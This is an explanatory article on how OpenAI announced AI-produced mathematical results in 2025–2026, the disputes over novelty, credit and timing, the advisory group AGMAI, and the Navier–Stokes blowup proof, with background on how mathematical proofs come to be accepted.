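# Why OpenAI turned to outside mathematicians in September 2026

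## What happened in September 2026, and how does a mathematical claim come to be accepted?

On 21 September 2026 OpenAI, the American company that makes ChatGPT, announced that an AI model had resolved more than 100 long-standing open problems across most areas of mathematics. The company was using the model internally but had not released it, and had begun training it only 24 days earlier. OpenAI also said it would take advice from a new, independent group of nine mathematicians, the Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence (AGMAI), based at the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton.

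The announcement was unusual for mathematics, where someone who has solved a problem normally shows people the solution. In a short web post, *Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence*, OpenAI gave a count of its results and left their release for later. According to Darth Sahara's (2026) summary for the Russian technology site iXBT, *OpenAI рассказала, как будет работать с независимой группой математиков*, the company also planned to consult the group on how significant a new result is, how to prepare it for publication and how to present it to other scholars.

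OpenAI announced the number on its own authority and wanted advice from outside mathematicians on how to release the details. The announcement did not mean that they had examined the results or that OpenAI had let them decide whether to publish. In AGMAI's launch notice, *Announcing the Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the nine mathematicians described their first task as advising on results that OpenAI "report have been produced by their internal model". By writing "report", they avoided taking a position on whether the proofs are correct. AGMAI also says on its website that it has no decision-making power at any AI company.

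### The sequence of events

| Date (2026) | Event |
| --- | --- |
| 28 August | OpenAI begins training the internal model. |
| 8 September | OpenAI publishes the model's solution of the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. |
| 11 September | Twenty-five winners of the Fields Medal, the best-known prize in mathematics, publish a letter objecting to the use of famous open problems as tests for AI. |
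| 21 September | OpenAI announces that the model has resolved more than 100 further problems. AGMAI announces its own creation the same day. |
| 29 September | AGMAI publishes recommendations. |
| 6 October | OpenAI releases a large collection of the model's results. |

OpenAI published the Navier–Stokes result on 8 September in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), and Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) covered it the same day. Accounts sometimes confuse this date with 21 September, when OpenAI announced more than 100 other results. The Harvard Crimson's *Harvard Math Professor Joins Independent Group Advising AI Companies on Research Standards* (2026), for example, could leave readers thinking that OpenAI announced them all on 21 September. The confusion probably comes from OpenAI's later post, which mentions both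 achievements in one sentence. That sentence uses the words "in addition to", so the count of more than 100 excludes Navier–Stokes.

The evidence for the date of the recommendations is weaker. *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, OpenAI's October release of the results, links to the group's advice at a web address ending in "sep29".

Palazzolo, in *How OpenAI Beat Math*, a newsletter from the technology news site The Information, put the October release at 722 papers. That does not match the September figure, which counted long-standing problems rather than papers. The model was also still in training when OpenAI first described it in September.

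The mathematician Martin Hairer, one of the nine, wrote in *Why I agreed to join AGMAI* (2026) that the original impetus for the group was OpenAI's response to the Fields medallists' letter. If so, OpenAI went from receiving the protest to enlisting outside advisers in ten days.

The Institute for Advanced Study (IAS) is a research centre in Princeton, New Jersey, founded in 1930 and independent of Princeton University. A small permanent faculty and a larger number of visitors do research there without teaching duties. The IAS gives the group technical support, which according to Hairer had so far been mainly help with computing, legal questions and communications.

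### Open problems and proofs

An open problem is a precisely stated mathematical question that nobody has yet answered with a proof. The Poincaré conjecture was an open problem for almost a century. In 1904, Henri Poincaré asked about three-dimensional spaces that are finite in extent and have no edge. If every loop of string in such a space can shrink to a point without leaving the space, must the space be a three-dimensional sphere, apart from some stretching and bending? The answer must be yes or no, and the question is precise enough to leave no dispute about what would count as an answer.

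A proof is a chain of deductions from axioms and earlier theorems to the statement in question, with each step following by logic alone. No amount of other evidence can replace it. In 1919 George Pólya conjectured that if you take the whole numbers up to any limit, at least half of them will have an odd number of prime factors (counting repeats, so that 8 has three). This holds for every limit from 2 to 906,150,256 but fails at 906,150,257, so testing the first 900 million cases would have given excellent evidence for a false statement.

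People talk of "resolving" a problem rather than proving a conjecture because the conjecture may be false, as the Pólya example shows. The Navier–Stokes result is also a negative answer, since it shows that, according to the equations, the speed of a smoothly moving fluid can grow without bound in a finite time.

In principle, a proof's correctness depends only on logic. In practice, mathematicians leave out steps that an expert can fill in, and they cite results from other papers that the reader has to trust or look up. A proof with every step written out would usually be far too long to read. Formalization does write out every step, in a language that a computer can check. Acceptance of an ordinary written proof therefore depends on people judging whether its gaps are harmless.

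### The usual route to acceptance

A mathematical result becomes accepted when enough of the people competent to judge it have satisfied themselves that it is right. No official body certifies theorems, but mathematicians have some settled habits for reaching agreement.

A mathematical claim starts with its authors, whom readers can question about the paper. Other mathematicians expect them to understand the argument well enough to defend it, repair it or withdraw it. Authors are also responsible for attribution, which means crediting the people and papers that the ideas in the proof come from. They usually begin by posting a preprint, a paper made public before any journal has reviewed it, on a server that screens submissions but does not referee them. Then they give talks. A seminar is a good test of a proof because the specialists in the room know from their own failed attempts where the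 difficulty lies, and they will ask about that step.

Meanwhile the authors submit the paper to a journal for peer review. An editor picks independent experts, who are normally anonymous and unpaid, and asks them whether the work is correct, new and interesting enough to publish. Reviewing a long paper can take more than a year, and the process is fallible. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath*, a project to test AI systems on unsolved problems, describes the evaluation of mathematical papers as "labor intensive and error-prone even for humans", so its designers look for problems whose solutions a computer can check automatically.

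A slower stage with no definite end follows publication. Other mathematicians use the new method on their own problems, shorten the argument, teach it to students, and perhaps find a second proof. An error that the referees missed has a fair chance of surfacing at this stage, when a result that relies on the theorem fails.

The Poincaré conjecture shows how long acceptance can take, even when the proof is right. In November 2002 Grigori Perelman, a mathematician in St Petersburg, posted a 39-page preprint that didn't mention Poincaré in its title or abstract. Two shorter preprints followed in March and July 2003, bringing the total to 68 pages. Perelman lectured on the work in the United States that April and answered questions from specialists. He never submitted any of it to a journal, but other mathematicians checked it anyway. Three pairs (Bruce Kleiner and John Lott, John Morgan and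 Gang Tian, Huai-Dong Cao and Xi-Ping Zhu) each wrote out the argument in full, over hundreds of pages, and all three accounts appeared in the middle of 2006. Kleiner and Lott found some incorrect statements and incomplete arguments in the preprints, all of which could be fixed with Perelman's own methods.

Perelman won, and declined, a Fields Medal that August. In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute had offered $1 million each for solutions to seven problems, the Millennium Prize problems, and the Poincaré conjecture was the only one solved before September 2026. The institute awarded Perelman the prize for it in March 2010, more than seven years after the first preprint. Unusually, no journal refereed the original papers. Skilled mathematicians checked them in public instead, and took about three years to get through the 68 pages.

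### How a company's announcement differs

On 21 September, OpenAI announced its results before publishing the proofs. Perelman, by contrast, had published a proof and left others to say what it proved. Readers can start looking for mistakes in a preprint the day it appears, but checking the results OpenAI was counting had to wait for the papers.

The company had followed custom more closely with Navier–Stokes. It published a written proof together with a formalization in Lean, a programming language and proof checker, and Quanta Magazine reported that the computer check gave mathematicians confidence in the result. TechSpot, a technology news site, noted at the time that outside mathematicians had yet to review the paper. This was not unusual, since preprints also go out before review, and the mathematicians had a written proof to examine.

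A larger difference is who takes responsibility for the argument. Melanie Matchett Wood, a Harvard mathematician and a member of the advisory group, told The Harvard Crimson that with AI output "usually there's no human who is willing to take responsibility". She also complained that such output often contains plagiarism, presents ideas unclearly and doesn't document how the work was done. OpenAI's October post gives its author only as "OpenAI". A company can stake its reputation on a document and correct it later, but a specialist who doubts a particular step needs a person who has understood that step. Mathematicians at OpenAI could presumably fill that role for some of the results, but it is hard to see how they could have done so for more than 100 problems across most areas of mathematics within a few weeks. OpenAI wrote that the pace had surprised them.

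Nobody outside OpenAI could use the model. This hardly matters for the truth of a theorem, because a reader can check a proof without knowing what produced it, but it matters a good deal for claims about the model. "More than 100 problems resolved" would mean something very different if the model had tried 150 problems than if it had tried 10,000. It would also depend on how much computing each attempt used and how much people steered it. While a model is unreleased, outsiders have to rely on the company for such figures. OpenAI supplied some of this information with the October release: statistics on the number of problems attempted, summaries of the model's reasoning for ten results, and an estimate that the average result took computing equal to about three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro, a version of its public product.

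Announcing early still had some merit. OpenAI wrote that its staff had been discussing how to tell mathematicians about the rapid progress so that the field could prepare and adapt, and people who spend years on a single problem benefit from hearing soon that a machine may have solved it. The claim was also believable, because the same model had just produced a computer-checked solution to a Millennium Prize problem. But a total alone was a poor warning. Mathematicians could tell from it that something large was coming, but it gave them very little they could check, use or learn from.

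OpenAI later conceded part of this by describing its manuscripts as "a form of raw research data", which experts would have to turn into scientific understanding. The description appears in *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*, which announced three more results on 26 October. On the usual route, the authors have done much of that work before anyone else sees the paper.

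## Which earlier AI mathematics announcements had been disputed?

OpenAI had been announcing mathematical results for more than a year before September 2026. Sometimes outside experts checked a proof before the announcement, and sometimes employees posted a claim on the social network X without that step. Mathematicians objected to all five of the best-known announcements. A wrong proof was the main problem in only one case. More often, the objections were to what OpenAI said about a correct proof, when it said it, or how badly the proof was written.

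| Date | What OpenAI announced | Who had checked it beforehand | Main objection |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| July 2025 | A gold-medal score on the problems of the International Mathematical Olympiad | Three former medallists | Bad timing |
| October 2025 | Solutions to ten "previously unsolved" Erdős problems | Apparently nobody outside the company | False novelty |
| February 2026 | Probable solutions to six of the ten First Proof problems | Experts who commented on some attempts | A false claim about one proof, and human help |
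| May 2026 | A disproof of Erdős's unit-distance conjecture | Outside mathematicians, who also wrote a companion paper | Missing citations |
| August 2026 | Ten results in mathematics and computer science | A computer proof checker; a few specialists received a draft | False novelty, missing credit, poor exposition |

### The Mathematical Olympiad, July 2025

The International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) is the leading mathematics competition for school students. Over two days, contestants write proofs for six problems, each worth up to seven points. On 19 July 2025, Alexander Wei, a researcher at OpenAI, announced that an experimental model had solved five of that year's problems. It had worked in the same two sessions of four and a half hours as the students, without the internet or other tools. Its score of 35 out of 42 was just enough for a gold medal.

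OpenAI had not entered the competition. According to Scientific American's *Can Writing Math Proofs Teach AI to Reason Like Humans?* (2025), three former IMO medallists graded the model's proofs, and OpenAI put the proofs online. Google DeepMind's model reached the same score, but Axios' *Google and OpenAI are vying for top AI mathlete* (2025) reported that Google had entered officially and that the IMO had certified its results. An outside check was certainly desirable, because no public model could do anything similar. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims a breakthrough in LLM reasoning on complex math problems* (2025) cited tests on the same six problems, where the best public model scored 13 points, short of the 19 needed for bronze.

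Under the official procedure, as Chen (2025) explains in *IMO 2024 and 2025* from experience as a grader, the graders first try the problem themselves and write a marking scheme for the likely kinds of partial progress. They then agree on a score with the leader of each student's team, who argues the student's case. OpenAI relied on three medallists instead. This probably made little difference, since the model had offered five full solutions and no answer to the sixth problem, which left few partial marks to argue about.

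The timing angered people at the competition. In *IMO 2025*, the blogger sragavan99 (2025), who had helped with the grading, complained that an AI company (evidently OpenAI) had announced its results within an hour of the students receiving their medals. Rival companies then rushed to announce theirs. Employees of another company brought laptops to the celebration dinner and asked graders to mark its solutions on the spot. Much of the press coverage that might have gone to the students went to the models.

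OpenAI and Google DeepMind disagreed about what the IMO had asked of them. *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard* (Willison, 2025) quotes both. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said that the IMO board had asked all AI companies to wait until independent experts had verified the official results and the students had received their acclaim. Noam Brown of OpenAI said that a board member had asked the company to wait until after the award ceremony, that it had done so, and that nobody had asked for a longer delay. Both accounts could be true, because OpenAI had no official role and may never have received the request that went to companies with one. Brown added that OpenAI had declined an invitation to a version of the contest in Lean, and that nobody had offered it one in ordinary language.

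The IMO's president, Gregor Dolinar, confirmed Google's official score of 35 points, The Sun (Malaysia) reported. But he also said, in Scientific American's *AI Took on the Math Olympiad*, that the IMO "cannot validate the methods" behind such results, including how much computing a model had used or whether people had helped it. sragavan99 went further and called any claim to be "officially graded" a misrepresentation at best, arguing that consulting a few graders is very different from going through the people who ran the marking. Chen thought the comparison with medals was more distracting than helpful, partly because problems 1 to 5 were unusually accessible that year and 45 contestants tied on 35 points.

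OpenAI's score stood, and it did not have to withdraw any mathematics. It may have complied with the literal wording of the request it received, but its announcement took attention from the teenagers on the one evening meant for them. OpenAI could have avoided this by waiting two days.

### The Erdős problems, October 2025

Three months later, in October 2025, OpenAI employees made an untrue claim about the company's GPT-5 model and the Erdős problems. Paul Erdős, a Hungarian mathematician who died in 1996, left hundreds of problems, some with cash prizes, and the mathematician Thomas Bloom runs a website that tracks them. Mark Sellke, a mathematician at OpenAI, posted that GPT-5 had dealt with ten Erdős problems "listed as open" and made partial progress on eleven more. Kevin Weil, OpenAI's vice-president for science, then repeated the news in stronger terms. eWeek's *GPT-5's Math 'Breakthrough'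 Gets F-Minus for Hype* quotes him as saying that GPT-5 had "found solutions to 10 (!) previously unsolved Erdős problems", and reports his claim that all of them had been open for decades.

Bloom called Weil's claim "a dramatic misrepresentation" (Fortune, 2025). GPT-5 had found papers, unknown to Bloom, that already solved the problems, so Weil was wrong to call them "previously unsolved". Sellke's phrase "listed as open" was accurate, because Bloom's site listed a problem as open when he knew of no solution.

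Other OpenAI researchers had echoed the claim, according to The Decoder, and Weil deleted his post. Sébastien Bubeck, a mathematician at the company, also deleted a post, which 100,000 people had seen, and said that readers had misunderstood him. The AI critic Gary Marcus didn't believe the explanation. Slashdot's *OpenAI's 'Embarrassing' Math* quotes reactions from rivals. Hassabis called the episode "embarrassing", and Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, made a pun at OpenAI's expense.

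The solutions were correct, since they came from published papers, but the claim that they were new was false. Searching a huge literature for forgotten answers is still a useful task for a model, and it made Bloom's site more accurate. A short message to Bloom before posting would probably have caught the error, and his public correction suggests that nobody at OpenAI had sent one.

### First Proof, February 2026

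First Proof was a test that 11 mathematicians devised to find out how well AI handles real research. They included Mohammed Abouzaid of Stanford, Lauren Williams of Harvard and Martin Hairer, who would join AGMAI seven months later. They picked ten lemmas (minor theorems on the way to a larger one) from their own unreleased papers so that a model could not look up the answers. However, an old copy of Hairer's website contained a sketch of the proof for the first problem, and a proof of something nearly identical to the ninth already existed. They published the ten statements on 5 February 2026 and their proofs on 14 February. Scientific American's *AI just got its toughest math test yet. The results are mixed* reported that the rules barred mathematical help from people.

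OpenAI posted attempts at all ten problems on 14 February. Jakub Pachocki, its chief scientist, wrote that six of them had "a high chance of being correct". Mathematicians were already pointing to possible gaps in at least one of the six. On 20 February, OpenAI wrote in *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) that it now believed its proof for problem 2 was wrong, after reading the organisers' commentary and other people's analysis. It still thought the other five, for problems 4, 5, 6, 9 and 10, were probably right.

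This mistake was more respectable than the one in October because Pachocki had hedged and OpenAI corrected itself within a week. It was also more worrying, because the company employs good mathematicians and had consulted experts, and they had still rated a wrong proof as probably right. Daniel Litt of the University of Toronto explains why such errors are hard to spot in *As AI keeps improving, mathematicians struggle to foretell their own future* (Howlett, 2026). A model may cite a published theorem as though it were stronger than it is, or make the crucial mistake deep inside a tedious calculation. Abouzaid said that the difficulty of checking was one of the main lessons of the first round.

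The model also had human help. OpenAI's staff sometimes suggested that it retry a strategy that had looked promising earlier. After hearing from experts, they asked it to expand or clarify parts of some proofs. They passed text back and forth between the model and ChatGPT for checking and formatting, and for some problems they chose the best of several attempts. The Stack's *OpenAI teases a new model capable of real mathematics research* called the prompting "rule-breaking". OpenAI volunteered these details and conceded that a properly controlled evaluation would have been cleaner. But this help makes it hard to say how much of the five proofs to credit to the model, which the exercise was meant to establish.

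Howlett reports that OpenAI finished with five apparently correct proofs and Google DeepMind's system, Aletheia, with six, although experts disagreed about one of Aletheia's. Together they solved as many as eight of the ten problems, at least partially. The organisers had obtained only two correct proofs from the best public models, and others trying to improve on that with public models solved just one more. Litt was impressed by the speed of progress but noted that the models had also produced "thousands and thousands of pages of garbage".

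Google said that no human had intervened in its attempts, and published an explanation of its method. Outsiders could not confirm this or measure OpenAI's interventions, because both companies had run their own unreleased systems. For the second round, the organisers therefore insisted on running every model themselves. They tested one OpenAI product, ChatGPT 5.5 Pro, and three systems from university teams. Harvard FAS reports that human referees judged the answers, that the testers did not know which system they were testing, and that OpenAI and Anthropic helped fund the experiment without conditions. Mathematicians therefore controlled both the test and the marking, which they had never done for OpenAI's own announcements.

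### The unit-distance conjecture, May 2026

On 20 May 2026 OpenAI announced its first result on a famous open problem, and this time it had brought in outside mathematicians before the announcement. Erdős had asked in 1946 how many pairs among *n* points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart. Points in a row give *n* − 1 pairs, and a square grid gives about 2*n*.

A grid gives more pairs of points at unit distance when the unit is chosen well. If a number *m* is the sum of two squares, *a*² + *b*², a step of *a* across and *b* up has length √*m*, and from most points of a large grid it lands on another grid point. Some numbers are sums of two squares in many ways, and each way supplies more pairs at distance √*m*. Shrinking the grid by a factor of √*m* turns these into unit distances. Erdős showed that the number of such pairs among *n* points grows at least as fast as *n*^(1 + *C*/log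 log *n*), where *C* is a constant. The extra term in the exponent shrinks to zero as *n* grows. Erdős conjectured that no arrangement could do much better, so the exponent would always approach 1.

The model disproved this by showing that there are arbitrarily large sets of *n* points with at least *n*^(1 + δ) unit distances, where δ is a fixed number above zero (OpenAI, 2026).

The proof starts from the grid, where each point corresponds to a number *a* + *bi*, with *i* the square root of −1. The model replaced these numbers with larger number systems in which every number has *f* complex coordinates instead of one. A box of fixed size then contains *n* points, where *n* is roughly *A*^*f* for some constant *A*. Number theory gives a great many steps that have length exactly 1 in every coordinate. Suppose these steps link each point in the box to about *B*^*f* others, with *B* greater than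 1. The number of linked pairs is then about *A*^*f* times *B*^*f*, which is *n*^(1 + δ) with δ = log *B* / log *A*, and δ stays the same as *f* grows. Finally, the proof keeps only one of the *f* coordinates of each point, which puts all the points in an ordinary plane with the linked pairs still one unit apart.

The hard part is finding number systems with more and more coordinates in which *A* and *B* don't move in the wrong direction. Number theorists had known since the 1960s how to build suitable families, called infinite class field towers, but few people working on distances between points had any reason to know about them. Will Sawin, a Princeton mathematician, explained another obstacle in the companion paper, *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture* (Alon, Bloom and colleagues, 2026). The natural way to generalise the grid is to fix one new number system and take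 more and more points from it, but this gives Erdős's old bound whichever system you choose, so nothing suggests that changing the system would help.

Nine mathematicians wrote the companion paper and commented on how the proof was checked. Litt said that Sellke and Mehtaab Sawhney of OpenAI had asked him to check it because he knew the relevant number theory, and that he soon convinced himself it was right. Timothy Gowers, a Fields medallist, heard about the result from Bubeck in a video call and at first thought that the model had proved the conjecture. He spent the evening wondering whether mathematicians were finished, and was relieved to learn the next morning that it was only a counterexample. Gowers did not have the background to check the details, but he wrote that he would have recommended acceptance "without any hesitation" if a human had submitted the paper to the *Annals of Mathematics*,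 perhaps the most prestigious journal in the field. Jacob Tsimerman, who had once briefly tried to build a counterexample himself, said much the same.

Bloom, who had corrected OpenAI in October, was another of the nine. He called the original proof completely valid but said people at OpenAI and the paper's authors had significantly improved it. The companion paper gives a shorter proof that leads to an explicit δ of about 6 × 10⁻³⁸. Sawin soon raised δ to 0.014 in *An explicit lower bound for the unit distance problem* (2026). By August OpenAI could list five further papers that built on the disproof.

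The objections to this announcement were mild. Melanie Matchett Wood, who would also join AGMAI, pointed out that OpenAI's paper did not properly cite closely related ideas in the literature. When human authors omit such a reference, readers assume they had the idea independently, but nobody can assume that of a model trained on most of the literature. Wood also noted that one success gives no information about the times AI had claimed a proof and been wrong. OpenAI did publish some figures on how often its models solved this problem with different amounts of computing, but not on the other Erdős problems it had tried.

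Ars Technica's *An OpenAI model solved a famous math problem that stumped humans* (2026) noted that OpenAI had given mathematicians early access and then published their reactions. This was both good practice and good publicity, and OpenAI's announcement included only the admiring reactions. The companion paper kept the reservations because the mathematicians wrote it themselves. The announcement remains by far the best of the five, but it might be hard to repeat. Victor Wang, another co-author of the companion paper, said that the final argument took only a few pages, which made the checking fairly smooth, and that people might have been less willing to check a longer one.

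### Ten results at once, August 2026

On 1 August 2026 OpenAI published ten results together, with nearly 250 pages of manuscripts. The results came from an early version of Astra, its planned next major model. The internal model behind the September results came later. The problems ranged from geometry and group theory to quantum computing and cryptography. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* said that Astra had found the arguments, people had prepared the manuscripts with its help, and the model had then formalized each argument in Lean. OpenAI took responsibility for the correctness of the proofs. It also released the model's account of how it had reached each result.

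In the first version of the announcement, OpenAI also said that the ten problems had seen "no progress on the main result for at least a decade". Complaints about two of the results led OpenAI to replace this within a week with a plainer statement that Astra had solved or made progress on long-standing open problems. Il Foglio's *What can we learn from Astra’s results on the ten maths problems?* (2026) found both versions in a web archive.

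One of these concerns how densely equal balls can fit together in spaces of very many dimensions. Astra had lowered the known upper limit on that density. Stephen Miller, a mathematician at Yeshiva University, said that a key argument in the proof came from a paper he and Henry Cohn had published in 2016, and that OpenAI had presented it as its own. He spoke of plagiarism and told Scientific American that the pattern "points to research misconduct". The magazine headlined its article *OpenAI’s latest math breakthroughs commit research misconduct, experts say*. Miller was an injured party, though, and no journal or research-integrity body had ruled on the charge. His complaint about credit is serious even without the word "misconduct", which implies an intention that is hard to establish from a missing citation.

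The other disputed result settled the long-standing question of whether every group is sofic. A group is a collection of operations that can be combined and undone, such as the rotations of a cube. It is sofic if you can imitate any finite part of it as closely as you like by shuffling a finite set of objects. Astra built a group that is not sofic. Francesco Fournier-Facio of Cambridge and some colleagues found that the key step combined ideas from two papers of 2016 and 2019. This contradicted the suggestion in OpenAI's announcement that the field had been at a standstill.

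Andreas Thom of the Dresden University of Technology, who co-wrote the 2019 paper, was more favourable. He had been looking for a way to make the strategy work since then, and Il Foglio reports that he admired how efficiently Astra had done it. He called the argument "creative and at the same time elementary". Thom and Gábor Kun, whose earlier work the argument combined, quickly wrote a follow-up paper that simplified and extended the result. So the theorem was new and valuable, and only the claim about the preceding decade was false. Fournier-Facio also thought that OpenAI's mathematicians had done their best to give credit in the manuscript, and blamed "the big PR machine" for the rest. An OpenAI spokesperson said that the company was meeting the standards expected of human mathematicians and would make small updates to the paper.

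That division of blame seems right for the group-theory result, where the manuscript was more careful than the announcement. It doesn't apply to Miller's complaint, which is about the manuscript itself.

Henry Yuen, a computer scientist, complained instead about how one of the ten results was explained. The result was a theorem about playing many copies of a quantum game at once. Yuen had proved a weaker version in 2016, and the full version had remained one of his favourite problems. The newsletter writer thezvi reproduced his reaction in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*. Yuen was impressed and presumed that the proof was correct, but the write-up disappointed him because it explained routine preparations at length, then introduced the crucial new step deep in the paper as if it were obvious. He said that in a human paper, this would make him suspect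 that the authors were hiding something. He had also spent an hour asking ChatGPT what the new technique meant and why anyone would think of it, without much success, and the Lean proof did not help with those questions.

Yuen had received a draft from Lijie Chen a couple of days before the announcement but was too busy to read it. There was far less outside checking than in May, and OpenAI's announcement named no outside mathematicians who had approved the results. Specialists in ten different fields could hardly have examined 250 pages in a couple of days. With a few weeks, some of them might well have recognised Miller's argument or the two papers on sofic groups.

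OpenAI also said the computing needed to find the ten solutions would cost about $2,000 at its public prices. Senén Barro of the University of Santiago de Compostela, in Science Media Centre Spain's *OpenAI announces the results of ten mathematical research problems*, compared this to a lottery winner who mentions only the price of the winning ticket. The figure leaves out failed attempts, staff time and the cost of building the model. Brown said OpenAI had tried and failed to solve other major problems, including at least some of the Millennium Prize problems, though it had not spent much on each.

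Soon after the announcement, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at OpenAI's rival Anthropic, gave the ten problems to his company's Claude Fable model with a generic prompt and no internet access. After a day it had solved five. The test doesn't show that the two models were equal, because Alpöge already knew that a model could solve the problems, and picking the right problems is part of the difficulty. But it suggested that some of the ten results depended as much on someone posing the problem to a model as on Astra's abilities. OpenAI had not published any comparison with its existing models.

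### The August meeting and the Astra launch

OpenAI was already talking to mathematicians about the future of their field. In early August, a few days after the ten results came out, about 40 people met for a day at its San Francisco offices. The Washington Post's *This may be the first academic profession to see its work taken* reports that the organisers had been planning the event for months, so it was not a response to the complaints. They wanted to discuss what would happen to research and teaching once AI was "robustly superhuman" at mathematics.

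Litt gave a talk called "The End of Mathematics" about a future, which he thinks unlikely, in which AI produces so much advanced research that there is little reason to employ or train human experts. Bryna Kra of Northwestern University objected to the idea that mathematics consists only of proving results, and said that a proof nobody understands does not become part of the literature. Kra had helped to organise the Leiden Declaration, a June statement on the responsible use of AI in mathematics. Wood, who also attended, told the newspaper that the best models over-explain the easy parts of an argument and rush through the hard ones. Yuen had found much the same.

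Tsimerman, one of the organisers, said that mathematicians had not agreed on what they wanted, and that the meeting was for dialogue rather than for any one decision. In May he had been one of the companion paper's nine outside authors, but in July, at the ceremony where he received one of the field's highest honours, he announced that he would soon join OpenAI to work on AI safety. Bubeck, another organiser, said that mathematics was interesting only insofar as mathematicians were learning from it. OpenAI's senior people had therefore heard the main criticisms directly more than a month before they announced any advisory group.

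In September, OpenAI released the model as GPT-6 Astra and cited the ten results as evidence of its ability. According to Axios' *AI is changing math*, the company now said that Astra had resolved or made "substantial progress" on decades-old problems. This claim was fair, and closer to the corrected wording than to the original. But mathematicians had understandably come to read these announcements as advertising, because a model release gives a company a reason to have impressive results ready on a particular date, and finding out who first had an idea can take weeks.

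### Outside checkers before September

OpenAI's rivals varied in how carefully they announced results. Google DeepMind waited for the IMO in 2025, and it published its AlphaProof Nexus system in the journal *Science*, with solutions to nine Erdős problems, according to Science Media Centre Spain's *AlphaProof Nexus*. Anthropic was often more casual than OpenAI. The Washington Post reports that Alpöge announced one result, a set of perpendicular vectors in 668 dimensions, in an X post consisting of 24,000 plus and minus signs, though a computer can at least test whether vectors are perpendicular. Anthropic also reported progress on a problem related to the Riemann hypothesis, after an employee told Claude to "take a real stab" at the hypothesis and then to keep going.

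OpenAI had used outside mathematicians before the advisory group. It had asked medallists to grade the Olympiad proofs, taken expert comments on First Proof, and given Litt and others the unit-distance proof before publication. Each time, OpenAI chose the reviewers itself, for one set of results, and the arrangement ended with the announcement. The reviewers mostly checked whether the mathematics was right.

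In September OpenAI turned instead to a standing group that could advise on successive releases, and asked it about significance and presentation rather than correctness. This suited the previous year's complaints, because an outside adviser could have questioned the phrase "previously unsolved" or insisted on a better explanation of Yuen's theorem without finding an error in a proof.

There was less evidence, though, that the September results were correct than there had been for the May proof. Specialists had read the May proof before OpenAI announced it, and nine mathematicians put their names to a version that others could check. AGMAI had not vouched for any of the September results.

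## Why was the Navier–Stokes announcement disputed?

The Navier–Stokes announcement of 8 September 2026 led to a more bitter quarrel than any earlier OpenAI announcement. Tristan Buckmaster of New York University (NYU) and Levent Alpöge had been working on closely related equations, partly with OpenAI's own products. Buckmaster said that OpenAI had pursued the Navier–Stokes problem when it heard of their progress, and had then offered him credit on terms that left out Alpöge, who worked at Anthropic. Neither said that OpenAI's theorem was false.

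### The problem and its four versions

The Navier–Stokes equations apply Newton's second law to a fluid such as water or air:

∂*u*/∂*t* + (*u* · ∇)*u* = −∇*p* + *ν*Δ*u* + *f*, with ∇ · *u* = 0.

Here *u* is the velocity of the fluid at each point and time. The left side is the acceleration of a small parcel of fluid, and the right side adds up the forces on it. The pressure *p* pushes the parcel towards lower pressure. The viscosity *ν* measures the friction between neighbouring parcels that move at different speeds. The last term, *f*, is any outside force, such as gravity or the push of a propeller. The condition ∇ · *u* = 0 means nothing can compress the fluid.

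The problem is whether a fluid that starts out moving smoothly must stay smooth forever, or whether its speed can grow without limit in a finite time, which is called a singularity or "blowup". Viscosity works against a blowup by evening out differences in speed, but the term (*u* · ∇)*u* can concentrate the motion into a smaller and smaller region. In 1934 Jean Leray proved that solutions always exist in a generalised sense, but he did not show that they stay smooth.

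Engineers have solved the equations numerically for decades, as the blog post *Navier-Stokes in the news* points out, so the task is to prove something about the solutions, not to find them. The New York Times' *OpenAI says it solved Navier-Stokes Millennium Problem in 88 hours* raised and dismissed the possibility that a blowup would mean real water could explode. The equations treat water as continuous at every scale, but real water consists of molecules.

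Charles Fefferman of Princeton wrote the official description of the Navier–Stokes problem for the Clay Mathematics Institute. It contains four statements, and a proof of any one of them counts as a solution.

| Statement | Where the fluid is | Outside force | What a proof must show |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | Infinite space | None | Every smooth start leads to a flow that stays smooth forever |
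| B | Space that repeats in all three directions | None | The same as A |
| C | Infinite space | Allowed, if smooth | Some smooth start and smooth force have no flow that stays smooth forever |
| D | Space that repeats in all three directions | Allowed, if smooth | The same as C |

"Smooth" means you can differentiate as many times as you like. In infinite space, the starting velocity and the force must also decrease quickly far away, and the fluid's total kinetic energy must stay bounded. The force has to be smooth because an infinite force would produce an infinite speed.

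Statement C allows an outside force and statement A does not, so C is not the exact opposite of A. A proof of C counts as a solution to the problem, but it leaves open whether a fluid can blow up without an outside force.

### What OpenAI's model proved

The model proved statements C and D. According to the main theorem of OpenAI's *Finite Time Blowup for Navier–Stokes*, for every positive viscosity, some smooth force confined to a bounded region and a limited time makes a fluid initially at rest blow up at time 1. As that time approaches, the fluid's highest speed grows without bound while its kinetic energy stays bounded.

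The proof chooses the flow first and works out the force afterwards. If you pick any velocity and pressure and rearrange the equation to read

*f* = ∂*u*/∂*t* + (*u* · ∇)*u* + ∇*p* − *ν*Δ*u*,

the flow automatically obeys the Navier–Stokes equations with that force. The difficulty is to find a flow whose speed becomes infinite while *f* and all its derivatives stay finite. The separate terms on the right all become enormous, so they have to cancel almost perfectly.

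The model's flow is a vortex in which fluid spirals in towards an axis and escapes along it. If τ is the time left before the blowup, the radius of the vortex core shrinks like τ^(1/2) and its height like τ^(1/2 − *h*), where *h* is a fixed number between 0 and 1/100, so the core becomes an ever thinner column. The speed in it grows like τ^(−1/2 − *h*). Multiplying the core's volume by the square of the speed gives a kinetic energy of about τ^(1/2 − 3*h*), which shrinks to zero even though the speed becomes infinite.

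The forces nearly balance inside the core and balance exactly far outside it, but in a ring-shaped region between them, a mismatch grows to infinity. The model corrected it by adding rapid ripples, or "pulses", to the flow. The velocity of a pulse averages to zero around the ring, but the momentum it carries does not have to. Fluid moving outward with too much spin and fluid moving inward with too little both shift spin outward. Two families of pulses in the right proportions supply the missing momentum, and an endless series of smaller corrections removes the remaining mismatch. The pulses need almost no outside push because the vortex amplifies them before viscosity damps them.

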